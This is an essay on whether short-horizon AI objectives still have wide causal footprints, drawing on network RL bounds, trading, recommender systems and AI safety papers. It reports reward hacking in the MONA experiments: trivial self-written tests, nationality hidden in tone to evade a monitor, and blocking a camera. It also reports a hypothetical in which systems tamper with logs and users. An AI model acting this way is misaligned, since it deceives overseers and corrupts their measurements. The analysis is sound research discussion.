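# Short-Horizon Objectives with Global Causal Footprints

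## What a short-horizon objective is and what its causal footprint covers

A short-horizon objective is a goal whose success or failure becomes final soon after a person or machine starts to pursue it, such as winning a point at tennis or selling a share for more than it cost a moment earlier. The causal footprint of an objective is everything in the world that its result depends on and everything that pursuing it changes. In financial markets and social media, goals that last seconds or hours depend on systems that span the world. Several proposals for keeping artificial intelligence (AI) safe rely on some version of the assumption that a goal that ends quickly also has a small footprint, and that assumption looks weakest in these two settings.

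If a household robot is told to clear a table within the hour, its success depends on the plates, its battery charge, a clear path to the kitchen and whether anyone is still eating. Almost nothing outside the house affects the result, so an election or a change in interest rates during that hour would not change whether the plates reach the sink.

A trading program might be told to earn a profit within the next second on a share that trades in several cities. Its horizon is one 3,600th as long as the robot's, yet its result depends on far more of the world, including the share's price in each city, the orders that other firms' programs send during that second, the exchange rates between the currencies, the cables that carry the prices, and any news that reaches a large holder of the share. Traders buy the share where it is cheap and sell it where it is expensive, so an order in one city soon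 affects the price in the others.

A kitchen and a stock market differ in many ways besides the time allowed. The comparison is a useful starting point because something other than the horizon makes the program's footprint wide. A few more terms are needed to explain what does.

### Horizons, and how long effects last

The objective horizon is the time over which results count towards the objective. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) gives the standard finite-horizon formulation, which measures an agent's performance by the expected sum of its rewards over a fixed number of stages, T. Problems with no fixed end usually use a discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) that shrinks each later reward, so the agent maximises r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on.

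A discounted sum has no sharp end, since the weights never reach zero. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) therefore defines an effective horizon, the number of steps that holds all but a small fraction ε of the total weight. For ordinary discounting by a factor γ, it is log ε divided by log γ, rounded up. With ε at one per cent, the effective horizon is 459 steps if γ is 0.99 and 7 steps if γ is 0.5.

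Those 459 steps take less than eight minutes if each lasts one second, and about fifteen months if each lasts a day. "Short horizon" therefore means little without specifying how long a step is and how much can happen in it.

The planning horizon is how far ahead a system looks when it chooses an action. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) treat it as a setting of the algorithm, whereas the evaluation horizon (their name for the objective horizon) is part of the problem. They generated 1,000 small random decision problems, scored every policy with the discount factor γ at 0.99, and planned with lower values of γ on a model estimated from limited data. Looking less far ahead could give a better score on the long-run measure, because planning far ahead with a poor model fits the plan to the model's errors. The best planning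 horizon grew longer with more data.

So a system can look only a short way ahead while pursuing a distant goal. The planner in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds the rewards of the next few steps to an estimate of the resulting position's long-run value. Anyone who measured only its look-ahead would misjudge how distant its goal is. In one test environment, planners that looked five and nine steps ahead ended at the same performance, though the nine-step planner got there faster.

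An agent with a short-horizon objective can also learn long-range behaviour. Myopic optimisation means choosing each action for its immediate result and ignoring later ones, which amounts to setting γ to zero. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) describe a training method that optimises this way but adds to each step's reward an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The agent can learn to carry out plans of many steps, even though its objective covers only one, because the overseer has looked ahead. They note that long-range behaviour can appear even when nobody arranges for it. Language models learn by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, yet they produce coherent paragraphs.

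*The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on why goal-directed systems might treat human intervention as undesirable, distinguishes the time needed to reach a goal from the planning horizon. If an agent looks ahead for less time than its goal needs, it never considers the chance that a human will step in. The paper's argument excludes, by definition, goals that an agent achieves almost instantly. This is sensible for the paper's purpose but leaves the one-second trade unexamined.

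None of these quantities determines how long the effects last. If the robot drops a plate, its objective still ends with the hour, but the plate stays broken. A finite-horizon objective is formally defined to give zero weight to results after the last step, so it neither rewards nor penalizes them. Pursuing a goal that ends within a second can therefore cause changes that last for years, as long as they are set in motion before the deadline.

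### Upstream and downstream

The upstream footprint is the part of the world the result depends on. Someone who wants a dry picnic this afternoon has an objective with a horizon of a few hours, but its upstream footprint includes weather systems hundreds of kilometres away. The downstream footprint is the part of the world that the system's actions change, whether or not the objective counts the change. Someone rinsing paint thinner out of a jar wants a clean jar within a minute, and the result depends on little beyond the jar and the tap, but the thinner flows to the sewage works and perhaps to the river.

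These two examples are opposites. The picnicker depends on a great deal and changes almost none of it. The share-trading program is like the picnicker when its order is small, because one small order among thousands has almost no effect on the price. When the order is large enough to move the price, the program is also like the person at the sink, because it affects other people's savings and other programs' decisions in ways its objective doesn't account for.

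A deadline shrinks the upstream footprint by excluding influences too slow to arrive in time. A harvest that fails next month cannot affect a profit that the program books this second. But the deadline does not remove influences that arrived earlier. The price at the start of the second already reflects last month's harvest, court rulings and central-bank decisions, to the extent that traders have reacted to them. An objective whose starting point reflects events all over the world therefore keeps those influences even when its horizon is short.

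### Coupling and scale

Coupling is how quickly and strongly a change in one part of a system reaches the others. On a railway line with a train every three minutes, one jammed door delays every train behind it, but on a line with a train every two hours, it may not affect the next train at all. In *Normal Accidents*, Charles Perrow, a sociologist who studied industrial disasters, reserved the phrase "tight coupling" for the extreme case, in which a system has no slack or buffer and a change in one part passes into another before anyone can intervene. Tightly coupled systems are also more efficient, which gives their owners a reason to keep them that way.

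How much of the world a given horizon can cover depends on how tightly its parts are coupled. A signal in optical fibre travels roughly 200,000 kilometres in a second, about five times the distance round the Earth, so programs linked this way can react to one another worldwide within a second. In a house, by contrast, very little that happens elsewhere can affect the dining table within an hour.

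The economist Herbert Simon generalized this idea in 1962, arguing that many complex systems are "nearly decomposable", meaning that their parts affect one another so weakly that, in the short run, each behaves almost as if it were alone. This suggests that a short horizon can keep an objective's effects mostly local, but only if the objective ends before the links between the parts have had time to act. Where those links are fast and strong, even a brief objective may last too long. *Simon on complexity* (2013) adds that in non-linear systems, where effects are out of proportion to their causes, it becomes hard to separate one part's influence from another's at all.

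Scale is the number of decisions or people, or the amount of money, that one objective or many copies of it govern. A person who puts the kettle on at half-time wants tea in three minutes. When a few million viewers do this together, power grid operators have to find extra electricity immediately, even though each viewer still only wants tea in three minutes. Repetition also adds to scale. An objective that lasts one second and then restarts governs 28,800 decisions in an eight-hour day, and each decision starts from a world that the earlier ones have changed.

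Writers on AI safety already treat time and scale separately. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) uses the term "broadly-scoped goals" for goals that apply to long timeframes, large scales, wide ranges of tasks or unprecedented situations. By this definition, a goal with a short timeframe can still be broadly scoped if it applies at a large scale.

### Does fixing the horizon fix the domain?

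A goal's domain is the part of the world within which its footprint stays. The robot and the trading program show that shortening the horizon, the time over which results count, does not always narrow the footprint. It remains open how much, if at all, a shorter horizon narrows the footprint when coupling and scale stay the same, and whether a wide footprint that nobody is trying to steer should cause worry.

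Several researchers propose short tasks as a way to make AI systems capable without giving them worldwide goals. Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, divide systems into those that produce work people can judge on its own merits, such as software or a bridge design, and those that pursue strategies nobody can assess with confidence until they have played out. They expect most of AI's power to come from the short-term kind, which they say "cannot by design have any long-term goals". This is close to true by definition as a claim about goals, but we can infer much less from it about effects, and Barak and Edelman acknowledge that short-term systems can carry many risks. Their "short-term" also has little to do with elapsed time, since a bridge design may take months.

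*Scheming AIs* (2023) makes the similar but narrower argument that much of the AI safety research people would want AI to do, such as monitoring other systems or interpreting their inner workings, does not seem to require especially long-term goals. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists a limited planning horizon among the designs that could prevent a system from gaming its instructions even when its overseers cannot detect the bad behaviour. It adds that a naive version might produce agents that cannot plan for the long term and so cannot do much of what people want from them.

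Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* that governments should not permit developers to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, because such agents have an incentive to deceive people and thwart human control. *Position* (2025) proposes that regulators look at the sequences of actions an agent takes on its own. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports a related concern from practice, that the persistence of long-running models gives them more opportunities to take unwanted actions.

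These proposals mainly guard against a system that pursues distant goals against the wishes of the people in charge of it. A short horizon might address that danger and still leave the system with a wide causal footprint. In that case, a rule that sorted systems by the length of their tasks would allow the trading program, and whether it should depends on which of three views is correct.

On one view, the horizon confines a goal, because a system has no reason to arrange anything that would pay off only after its deadline. On a second view, coupling and scale matter as much as the horizon, because in a fast, closely linked system even a second is long enough to reach almost everywhere. On a third view, a wide footprint matters only if the system has an influence incentive, meaning that every best policy for its objective changes some feature of the world or its users, compared with doing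 nothing. Someone planning a picnic has no such incentive, because they depend on the weather but cannot change it.

Four cases test these views. High-frequency traders are firms whose programs trade large volumes in fractions of a second and hold what they buy only briefly. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes, while many such programs were trading. Makers of viral content want attention within hours, and their audience may be anywhere in the world. The last case is engagement-based ranking, in which a platform orders what each user sees by the predicted chance that the user will click, watch, comment or share, and does so again each time the user opens the app.

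## The case that a short horizon confines a goal

People who think a short horizon confines a goal argue that benefits arriving after the deadline are not worth arranging. A shopper with ten minutes before the last bus will not apply for a job at the supermarket to get the staff discount, however useful the discount would be on later trips. If the same reasoning holds for machines, people could build very capable systems whose goals extend little beyond their assigned tasks.

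There is also a mathematical argument for this view. If influences travel from place to place one step at a time, most of the world is too far away to matter before the deadline. This argument applies to the upstream footprint, while the argument about motives applies to the downstream footprint because it concerns what a system will try to change.

### Why a deadline weakens the pull towards power

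Much of the worry about advanced AI starts from instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals would find the same means useful, such as staying in operation, keeping their goals unchanged and acquiring resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used it to argue that catastrophe is the default outcome of building a superintelligent machine. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* uses decision theory to examine the thesis. In one example, an agent's only goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Stopping first to improve its own mind, invent new technology or stockpile resources would delay the milk, and so be irrational by the agent's own standard.

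The example relies on a distinction between what would be useful to have and what is worth pursuing. Gallow points out that a billion dollars would help him with his aims, but he is very unlikely to try to become a billionaire because he values the time it would take more than the wealth. A short horizon makes every such detour harder to justify, because time is the agent's scarcest resource.

The milk example is weak evidence on its own, and Gallow does not claim otherwise. Instrumental convergence is a thesis about what agents are likely to do, and he grants that a few goals with no use for extra resources do not count against it. The example also depends on the detours being slow. If the agent could take over the city's traffic lights in two seconds and save five minutes on the road, the goal of delivering the milk as soon as possible would favour doing so, and the goal's downstream footprint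 would include everyone waiting at those junctions.

His more general result gives the view a little more support. Gallow supposes that an agent's desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and asks whether rationality alone makes some choices more likely than others. He finds biases towards choices that leave less to chance, towards preserving one's desires, and towards choices that open up more choices later. He finds no bias towards acquiring resources or technology as such. The bias towards opening up later choices matters only to an agent that has later choices to make, so it doesn't apply to an agent whose objective ends with a single choice.

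The philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes the danger more seriously than Gallow does, but he agrees that deadlines reduce it. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) concerns systems that actively try to gain and keep power in ways their designers did not intend. A long-term objective gives a system more time to gain and use power. It also makes temporary sacrifices worthwhile, such as behaving well during testing so that developers will deploy the system. A system with a short-term objective has much less time, so it has weaker incentives to deceive people or gather resources for the long run. Carlsmith suggests that such a system would also be more willing to give up a form of power once it no longer needed it.

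Carlsmith thinks short-sightedness "might well help", but gives reasons not to rely on it. A very capable system can do a lot of harm in a short time, and the safe length of time shrinks if the system becomes able to do more in it. People and institutions have long-term aims, and competition will push them to automate running factories, companies and scientific experiments. Developers may also fail to get the short-term goal they wanted, because they mostly select systems by performance and don't control the goals directly. He expects training on tasks with many sequential steps to produce longer-term goals by default. But he also notes that short-sightedness is a fairly coarse property, which may make it easier to instil and check for than most.

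Bengio, Cohen and colleagues turn this reasoning into a rule by proposing to bar sufficiently capable long-term planning agents. They define such an agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer plans that it expects to serve a given goal better over a long time horizon. Whether the rule covers a system therefore depends on the length of its horizon. They also doubt that safety tests would expose a capable long-term planning agent, because an agent that can wait has reason to behave well while people are watching. An agent whose objective ends within hours gains much less from building a good reputation.

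### Short-term machines and long-term people

Barak and Edelman argue, roughly, that the world would lose little by banning long-term planners, which would make a ban easier to accept. They base this on the difficulty of prediction. An elaborate weather model beats a simple one for a matter of days, and then its advantage fades until both do no better than the seasonal average. They expect company strategy and politics to behave the same way, with superior intelligence bringing diminishing returns as the horizon grows. They imagine a firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers competing against a firm that consists entirely of AI, and they see no strong reason to think the all-AI firm would win.

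They also argue that training favors short objectives. Suppose a system is rewarded only after a long series of actions, each with some chance of leading to a dead end. Its chance of reaching the reward falls exponentially with the length of the series, and so does the useful signal it can learn from. Developers will therefore tend to train on short objectives anyway, and a long-term goal should emerge from such training only if it correlates with the short-term one.

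Barak and Edelman argue that a system trained to do its best on each task separately has no reason to sacrifice its score on one task to raise its scores on later ones. For example, a system that writes software and the tests for its own future work would have no reason to write a faulty test, accept a low mark for it, and get easy marks afterwards. They support this with an observation about the language model GPT-3. Once a text has repeated the word "blah" about ten times, the next word is very easy to predict, so a model that maximised its total accuracy over its own output would accept a few bad predictions and then repeat "blah" forever. GPT-3 does not do this. But GPT-3 learned from text that people had written, so it could not have gained from this trick during training, and the observation is weaker evidence about systems that learn from the results of their own actions.

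Barak and Edelman call a goal long-term if it requires planning over large scales of time, complexity and number of agents. One of their examples of a short-term goal is choosing a mix of shares today to maximise next week's return. The investor does not have to plan years ahead, but the return still depends on what millions of other people do during the week. Because the definition includes the number of agents as well as time, it is hard to tell how much of a goal's confinement comes from its short horizon.

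Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), agreed in a reply that deliberately focusing on narrow, short-term systems could significantly postpone the point at which alignment failures become fatal, though not indefinitely. His main disagreement was that long-term goals might arise even if nobody wanted them.

Suppose a firm wants an AI system to write code. The firm can judge the code on paper and ask the system to explain its choices, or it can run the code and see how it performs and what users say in the first hour. Running the code usually gives better results, so competition pushes firms to do that. A system trained on the first hour's figures will learn whatever improves them, including altering logs, destroying complaints and manipulating users. The firm later discovers some of the tampering, perhaps by talking to users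 or noticing that they have not come back, and trains the system on those cases as examples of what not to do. The system may learn not to tamper, or it may learn to avoid only the tampering that the firm would eventually catch. If it learns the latter, it is taking account of what people will discover weeks from now, and the firm has accidentally lengthened the system's horizon.

A sceptic in the same discussion answered that such tampering would hurt businesses themselves, as a dishonest employee does, and that they would take serious steps to prevent it. Christiano agreed that they would notice, but feared they would choose the quickest remedy, more training on the cases they had caught. He made what he called a wild guess that there was about a 40 per cent chance of a significant problem with this kind of tampering if developers kept using roughly the same techniques.

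The example counts against confinement even before the horizon grows. During the first hour, the system's score depends on the logs, the complaints and the users' state of mind, so it can gain by interfering with each of them. Christiano also imagined this happening across an economy, with many systems each succeeding at a separate short task by undermining the people who evaluate it. Each system can affect only the inputs to its own score, but together they could corrupt most of the measurements that people use to run things.

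A partial answer is that someone who cannot produce a good plan may still be able to recognise one. Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* gives the example of a person who wants to make a billion dollars by the end of next year, legally and ethically, but has no idea how. An AI system can work out the steps, but it cares only about the immediate reward for each suggestion. If the person can tell good suggestions from bad ones, the system's best way to get that reward is to suggest steps that really do lead to the money. Only the person then has a long horizon. If the person is a poor judge, the likely result is plans that look good but don't work, which is a much milder failure than a plan for seizing power.

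Carlsmith gives several reasons for doubt. Some tasks may be too hard for people even to check, developers may be unable to build a system with purely short-term goals, someone could easily turn such a system into a long-term optimiser, and systems that pursue long-term goals directly may outcompete it. I would add that even an honest plan for making a billion dollars changes many other people's lives. The short horizon limits the system's goal but not the size of its plan, which depends on what the person asked for.

 

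### How far an influence travels before the deadline

Engineers who study networks have worked out how far an influence can travel before a deadline, for reasons unrelated to AI safety. In *Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Networked Systems* (2019), Qu, Wierman and Li wanted a practical way to train many controllers at once in systems such as wireless and traffic networks. Each controller's results depend, in principle, on the state of every other, which makes large networks difficult to handle. But distant controllers barely matter when future rewards are discounted, and their method relies on this fact.

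Suppose each road junction in a city has its own controller, which observes only that junction. A junction's next state depends on its current state, its controller's action, and the states of the adjoining junctions. At every step, each controller receives a reward between 0 and a maximum r. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is the discount factor.

Now change the state of one distant junction. After one step the change can have reached only the adjoining junctions, after two steps the junctions next to those, and so on, one link at a time. A junction more than k links away therefore cannot affect the rewards at steps 0 to k. It can affect rewards from step k+1 onwards, and even if it changed every one of them from nothing to the maximum, the difference would add up to

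rγ^(k+1) + rγ^(k+2) + rγ^(k+3) + … = rγ^(k+1)/(1−γ).

In a ring of 1,000 controllers with γ = 0.9 and r = 1, each controller can collect at most 1/(1−0.9) = 10. For any given controller, 899 of the others are more than 50 links away, so nothing they do can affect it before step 51. Even if all 899 change at once, they can shift its total by at most 0.9^51/0.1, or about 0.05, which is less than half of one per cent of the maximum.

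This bound is small because the horizon is short. As a share of the possible total, it is γ^(k+1). If γ rises to 0.99 on the same ring, the limit on what those 899 controllers can do rises from about 0.5 per cent of the total to about 60 per cent. With a fixed deadline, an objective that counts only the 50 rewards from step 0 to step 49 does not depend at all on anything 50 or more links away.

*Scalable spectral representations for multi-agent reinforcement learning in network MDPs* (2024) includes a proof, credited to Qu and colleagues, that the same rate of decay holds when each agent also reacts to its neighbours' states. *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked Systems with Average Reward* (2020) drops the discount, so that rewards in the distant future count as much as immediate ones. Distant agents still have an exponentially small effect, provided that the interactions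 between agents stay within a certain bound. This counts against the view that the horizon is what confines a goal, because in this case weak coupling confines it without a short horizon.

The derivation also limits only how much a disturbance counts toward the objective. On the ring of 1,000, a change at one controller can reach every other within 500 steps, and the argument doesn't show that it fades on the way. With γ = 0.9, the objective gives almost no weight to what happens at step 500, but the junction on the far side of the ring may still be jammed.

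### Training on one step at a time

MONA, which trains on one step at a time under an overseer's approval, offers an experimental test. Farquhar and colleagues compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximise the sum of its rewards over a whole task. In the main comparison, both methods received the same rewards, so they differed in how far ahead the training optimised. The researchers were looking for multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward by combining several steps into a strategy that its designers would not want.

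One environment comes close to Barak and Edelman's system that writes its own tests. A version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash model read a programming problem, wrote ten tests for it, and then wrote a program. Another language model marked the tests for validity and correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered, and the program's mark depended on how many of those tests it passed. Over ten training runs, ordinary reinforcement learning led the model to write correct but trivial tests, then programs that passed them but did badly on the team's hidden tests. With MONA, the model earned less visible reward but did better on the hidden tests. So training that added the steps together produced something very like the sacrifice of early marks for later ones that Barak and Edelman dismissed, while step-by-step training did not.

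The loan environment tested concealment. The model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The team built the data so that the correct decision matched the applicant's nationality every time but matched the sign of the applicant's cash flow only 70 per cent of the time, which gave the model an incentive to hide nationality in the rewritten text. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced scores higher than an honest model could reach, while the monitor's penalty stayed below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1.

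The model had learned to hide nationality in its tone. In one example, it described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an English teacher's identical finances with suspicion. When the team swapped only the nationality labels, the model's performance dropped sharply, which showed that nationality was driving the decisions. The MONA-trained model scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and swapping the labels did not affect its performance.

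The overseer seems to have contributed little in this environment. In one run the team accidentally reversed the monitor's sign, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the results hardly changed. They think the model was already disinclined to mention nationality before training.

In the third environment, the team varied the horizon directly. An agent on a small grid earned a reward of 1 for pushing a block into a hole and lost 0.01 for every step. A camera watched the hole and ended the task when it saw a block go in, but the agent could earn the reward for two blocks by first pushing one in front of the camera. With good approval and a horizon of one step, the agent did what the team intended. As the horizon grew, it learned to block the camera. When the team added noise to the approval, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task at all, but even with a lot of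 noise it performed well without cheating over a range of horizons.

These are small, artificial settings, and two of the three have only two steps. They are still good evidence for the view's claim about motives, because whether the unwanted strategy appeared depended on the horizon the team set. Farquhar and colleagues also prove a result about control incentives. An agent has a control incentive over something if it could do better by controlling that thing directly. An ordinary agent has one over every state and reward from now to the end of the task, whereas a MONA agent has one only over the present state, reward and approval.

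The present approval is on that list, so the agent still has a reason to mislead the overseer about the step it is taking. The team says explicitly that MONA does not address reward hacking within a single step. In the coding environment, for instance, a model could write a program that recognises each expected test and prints the stored answer. David Lindner, one of the method's designers, made the same point on the podcast AXRP (2025). MONA also doesn't guarantee that a model won't pursue longer schemes. It removes the incentive that reinforcement learning would otherwise create, but a model might have picked up a tendency to scheme from another part of its training.

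The protection also fails if later results get back into the reward. In a variation on the loan task, the team replaced the overseer's judgement with a trial run. A frozen copy of the model made the loan decision, and the result was used as the approval for the rewritten application. The trained model still optimised a single step, but it went back to encoding nationality in its tone because that swayed the frozen copy. A one-step objective can therefore still reward a strategy that works through later events, if the reward already contains a forecast based on them.

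The paper's advice on choosing a step matters most for confinement. Farquhar and colleagues recommend that a step be safely smaller than the smallest one in which the agent could have an unacceptably dangerous effect. That step might be quite long for a weak system, but they think it may have to be short for a strongly superhuman one, and they do not know how short. Whether a one-step horizon is safe therefore depends on how much the agent can change in one step, rather than on the step's duration alone. They also expect the method to reduce performance, since an agent that learns only what its overseer can follow will miss good strategies that look strange. They do not recommend it for present systems.

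### What the view takes for granted

The network argument works because each junction responds only to the junctions next to it. But many systems have something that everybody watches, such as a published price or a list of the day's most popular videos. Anyone who can move the price is one or two links from everyone who reads it, so no agents are distant enough for the bound to exclude.

The argument also requires long chains between places. The ring example favors it because reaching the far side takes 500 steps. If the longest chain among the same 1,000 controllers were six links, a change at the farthest one would arrive while rewards still had more than half their weight at γ = 0.9, and many real networks do have short chains. Chain length also doesn't determine how many controllers one objective governs, which is why some writers want limits on a goal's scale as well as on its time.

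The argument about motives instead assumes that a system's actions stop mattering once its objective is settled. Carlsmith's grid example is a reminder that much harm requires no ambition. An AI system that runs an electricity grid has a flawed objective, and in certain storms it sends power to one town and none to another. It never tries to gain control of anything, and a shorter horizon would not restore the power.

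Developers already want their systems to care about what happens after the conversation ends. As Carlsmith observes, a company may train a chatbot on short exchanges, but it wants the chatbot to refuse to help build a bomb even if the bomb would not go off for ten years. A system that gave no weight to anything after its deadline would have no motive to cause or prevent that explosion. Carlsmith thinks people could compensate by reasoning about the long-term effects of the system's proposals. That is plausible when the system writes a research paper that somebody reads before acting on it, but much less plausible when the system acts a thousand times before anyone could read its first proposal.

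## The case that coupling and scale matter as much

Few of the systems people worry about look like the ring of 1,000 controllers. Signals cross the planet in a fraction of a second, a few links often connect any two members of a network, and a program that finishes one short task usually starts another. Someone who thinks coupling and scale matter as much as the horizon can accept everything the network argument proves and still deny that it applies to these systems.

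### How far a signal can travel

Once an objective has begun, a new event can affect it only if the event's influence arrives before the deadline, so the objective's reach is at most the speed of the signal multiplied by the horizon. Light in a vacuum covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a one-millisecond objective cannot depend on anything that happens during that millisecond more than 300 kilometres away. *Relativistic statistical arbitrage* (Wissner-Gross and Freer, 2010), a physics paper about trading between distant exchanges, gives light's travel time as about 1.1 milliseconds between London and Paris and 67 milliseconds between opposite points on the Earth's surface.

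Light travels about a third slower in optical fibre than in a vacuum, so a signal takes a tenth of a second to reach the opposite side of the Earth, even if the cable follows the shortest route. Any longer horizon leaves the whole planet within reach, so cutting a goal's horizon from a year to a minute excludes nowhere on Earth. To keep Paris out of reach of an objective in London, a designer would have to cut the horizon to about a millisecond.

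A system needs a longer horizon to gain from changing something far away than to be affected by it, because the effect of the change has to come back before the deadline. A round trip to the far side of the planet takes 134 milliseconds at the speed of light and about 200 in fibre. So if the horizon is 150 milliseconds and the signals go by fibre, events there can affect the system's result, but the system cannot gain from disturbing them.

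All this sets an upper limit on reach but doesn't measure influence. In the hour that the household robot has to clear the table, light could travel more than a billion kilometres, farther than Jupiter. What happens to the plates still depends on almost nothing outside the house, because a signal has an effect only where something responds to it.

Wissner-Gross and Freer also modelled how far a price change spreads compared with how far it could. Their model is a line of exchanges, spaced a distance h apart, that trade closely related shares. Traders at each exchange push the local price, at a rate a, towards the average of the last prices they saw from the two neighbouring exchanges. When signals travel between neighbours in much less time than traders take to adjust prices or prices take to swing, a swing of angular frequency ω moves down the line at a speed of h√(aω). It fades to a little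 over a third of its size after a distance of h√(a/ω).

Suppose the exchanges are 100 kilometres apart and a is 1 per second. A swing that takes about ten minutes from peak to peak (ω = 0.01 per second) then moves along the line at 10 kilometres a second, one thirty-thousandth of the speed of light, and fades to about a third of its size after 1,000 kilometres. If traders respond a hundred times faster, the same swing travels ten times as fast and ten times as far, and if they don't respond at all, it doesn't spread.

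Fast swings travel much less far in this model. One that repeats three times a second fades to a third of its size within 25 kilometres when a is 1 per second, well before the next exchange. That figure is rough because the derivation assumes that prices differ little between neighbours, which is not true for swings this fast. Real exchanges also have direct connections that skip the places in between. The model is still useful for separating the speed of light, which limits how far an influence could go, from the strength of the coupling, which determines how much of that distance it covers.

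### Short chains

The same separation applies to networks. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the 899 most distant controllers on the ring could shift a possible total of 10 by at most about 0.05.

Now rearrange the 1,000 controllers around hubs. Put 972 of them in 27 districts of 36 members each, connect every member to its district's hub, and connect the 27 hubs to one central controller. Any two members of different districts are four links apart, because the path runs up to one hub, through the centre and down through another hub. For any given member, 936 of the other 999 controllers are more than three links away. The bound on what those 936 can do, with k = 3, is

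γ^(k+1)/(1−γ) = 0.9⁴/0.1 ≈ 6.6

out of a possible 10. The discount factor is the same as before, and the limit has risen from half of one per cent of the total to about two-thirds of it. A bound that loose says almost nothing.

A short enough horizon would still bring the limit on the hub network back to half of one per cent, but γ would have to fall from 0.9 to about 0.26. With a one per cent cut-off, that reduces the effective horizon from 44 steps to 4. So the horizon still matters, but the designer has to cut it about tenfold to make up for the shorter chains, and a controller that looks only four steps ahead may not be much use.

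The bound also describes only the worst-case influence of distant controllers. Suppose each hub reports the average of its members' readings, the centre averages the hubs, and every member reacts to the central figure. All members are within four links of each other, but one that raises its reading by 1 moves the central figure by only 1/972, so it has little effect on the others.

If all 972 members run copies of the same program and raise their readings together, the central figure moves by 1. Only the number of decisions that one program governs has changed, not the horizon or the network, which seems to me the clearest reason to treat scale separately from coupling. The hub protects people from a mistake by any one neighbour, but not from the same mistake made by a thousand neighbours at once.

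### Why slack matters

Counting links leaves out how much time people have to catch a problem as it passes from one link to the next. Perrow's account of industrial accidents is mostly about this. In a loosely coupled system, people can delay a step, reorder the work, or use a spare part or another method. In a tightly coupled one, they have only the buffers the designers planned.

Perrow combined this with a second property, interactive complexity, meaning that parts affect one another in ways nobody planned and operators cannot readily see. He classed dams as tightly coupled but fairly simple, universities as complex but loosely coupled, and nuclear power stations as both complex and tightly coupled. In systems with both properties, he argued, some small failures will inevitably combine into large accidents, however careful the staff are. He also doubted that more safety devices would solve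 the problem, because each device adds another part that can interact with the rest.

His leading example was the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear power station. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped through it, but a light on the control panel led the operators to think the valve had closed. Other readings suggested that the system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply. Their aim of preventing overfilling had a horizon of minutes. About half of the reactor's core melted, and the clean-up took some fourteen years.

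Perrow placed industries on his chart by judgement rather than measurement, so it does not show how much shorter a horizon must be to compensate for a given loss of slack. Researchers who study organisations with good safety records, such as aircraft carriers, have also disputed his claim that accidents are inevitable. But a modest version of his point survives both objections. A mistake stays brief only if there is time to correct it, and that time depends on the surrounding system. Shortening the horizon of whoever makes the mistake does not add to that time.

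### Small effects that accumulate

People who cut across the corner of a lawn each save a few seconds. Suppose each crossing wears bare one ten-thousandth of the strip they walk on, and a twentieth of the bare ground grows back each day. The bare patch stops growing when daily wear equals daily regrowth. It settles at 2 per cent of the strip with ten crossings a day and at 80 per cent, enough to form a path, with 400.

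If n decisions in each period add an effect of size e, and a share s of the accumulated effect fades in each period, the total settles at ne/s. The horizon of a single decision does not appear in this formula. When people wear down a lawn by walking across it, for example, each walker's objective ends at the far edge of the grass. Having fewer walkers or faster-growing grass would save the lawn, but asking walkers to think only about their next three steps would not.

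Machines can make n, the number of decisions, very large. A one-second objective governs 28,800 decisions in an eight-hour working day. If each one shifts something by one part in a million in the same direction, and none of the shifts fade, the total is about 3 per cent by evening. Each episode contains too little of that change for its objective to register, even if the designers included a penalty for it.

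This argument requires effects that last longer than the gap between decisions, because otherwise nothing accumulates. The effects must also point in the same direction. Ten thousand equal nudges in the same direction add up to ten thousand times one nudge, but in random directions they typically add up to about a hundred times one nudge, because the total of random effects grows with the square root of their number. The effects of people with different aims will partly cancel out, but those of copies of one program pursuing one objective are much less likely to. The formula also treats e and s as fixed, although people may adapt (the gardener may put up a fence), so applying it to any real platform requires measurement.

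Repetition can also lengthen the horizon of a system designed to be short-sighted. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes how this could happen to a video recommender. For each video it could show next, the recommender predicts how long the user will keep watching in that session, and it shows the video with the highest prediction. It chooses one video at a time and does not plan ahead. The company records what users do, retrains the predictor on those records, and deploys the new version.

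After each round, the predictions reflect what the previous version went on to show later in the session, so choosing the video with the best predictions improves on that version's whole sequence of choices. Carroll and colleagues show that, if the predictions are accurate enough, repeating this cycle converges on what a long-range planner would do. They conclude that such a system's effective horizon is the longest horizon among the quantities it predicts. A system that predicted only the next click would not gain a longer horizon this way. Carroll and colleagues also warn that accurate predictions are hard to get, that real users and videos keep changing, and that platforms filter and reorder the results, so nobody knows how far the process goes in practice.

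### When a shorter horizon makes things worse

The paper is mainly about how AI systems change the people they serve. In its model, a person's state of mind, which includes their preferences, beliefs and moods, determines how they rate each of the system's actions, and those actions can change their state of mind. A system that adds up the ratings as people give them may get a higher total by changing the person than by serving them as they are. Carroll and colleagues are therefore concerned with the incentive to influence a person's state of mind.

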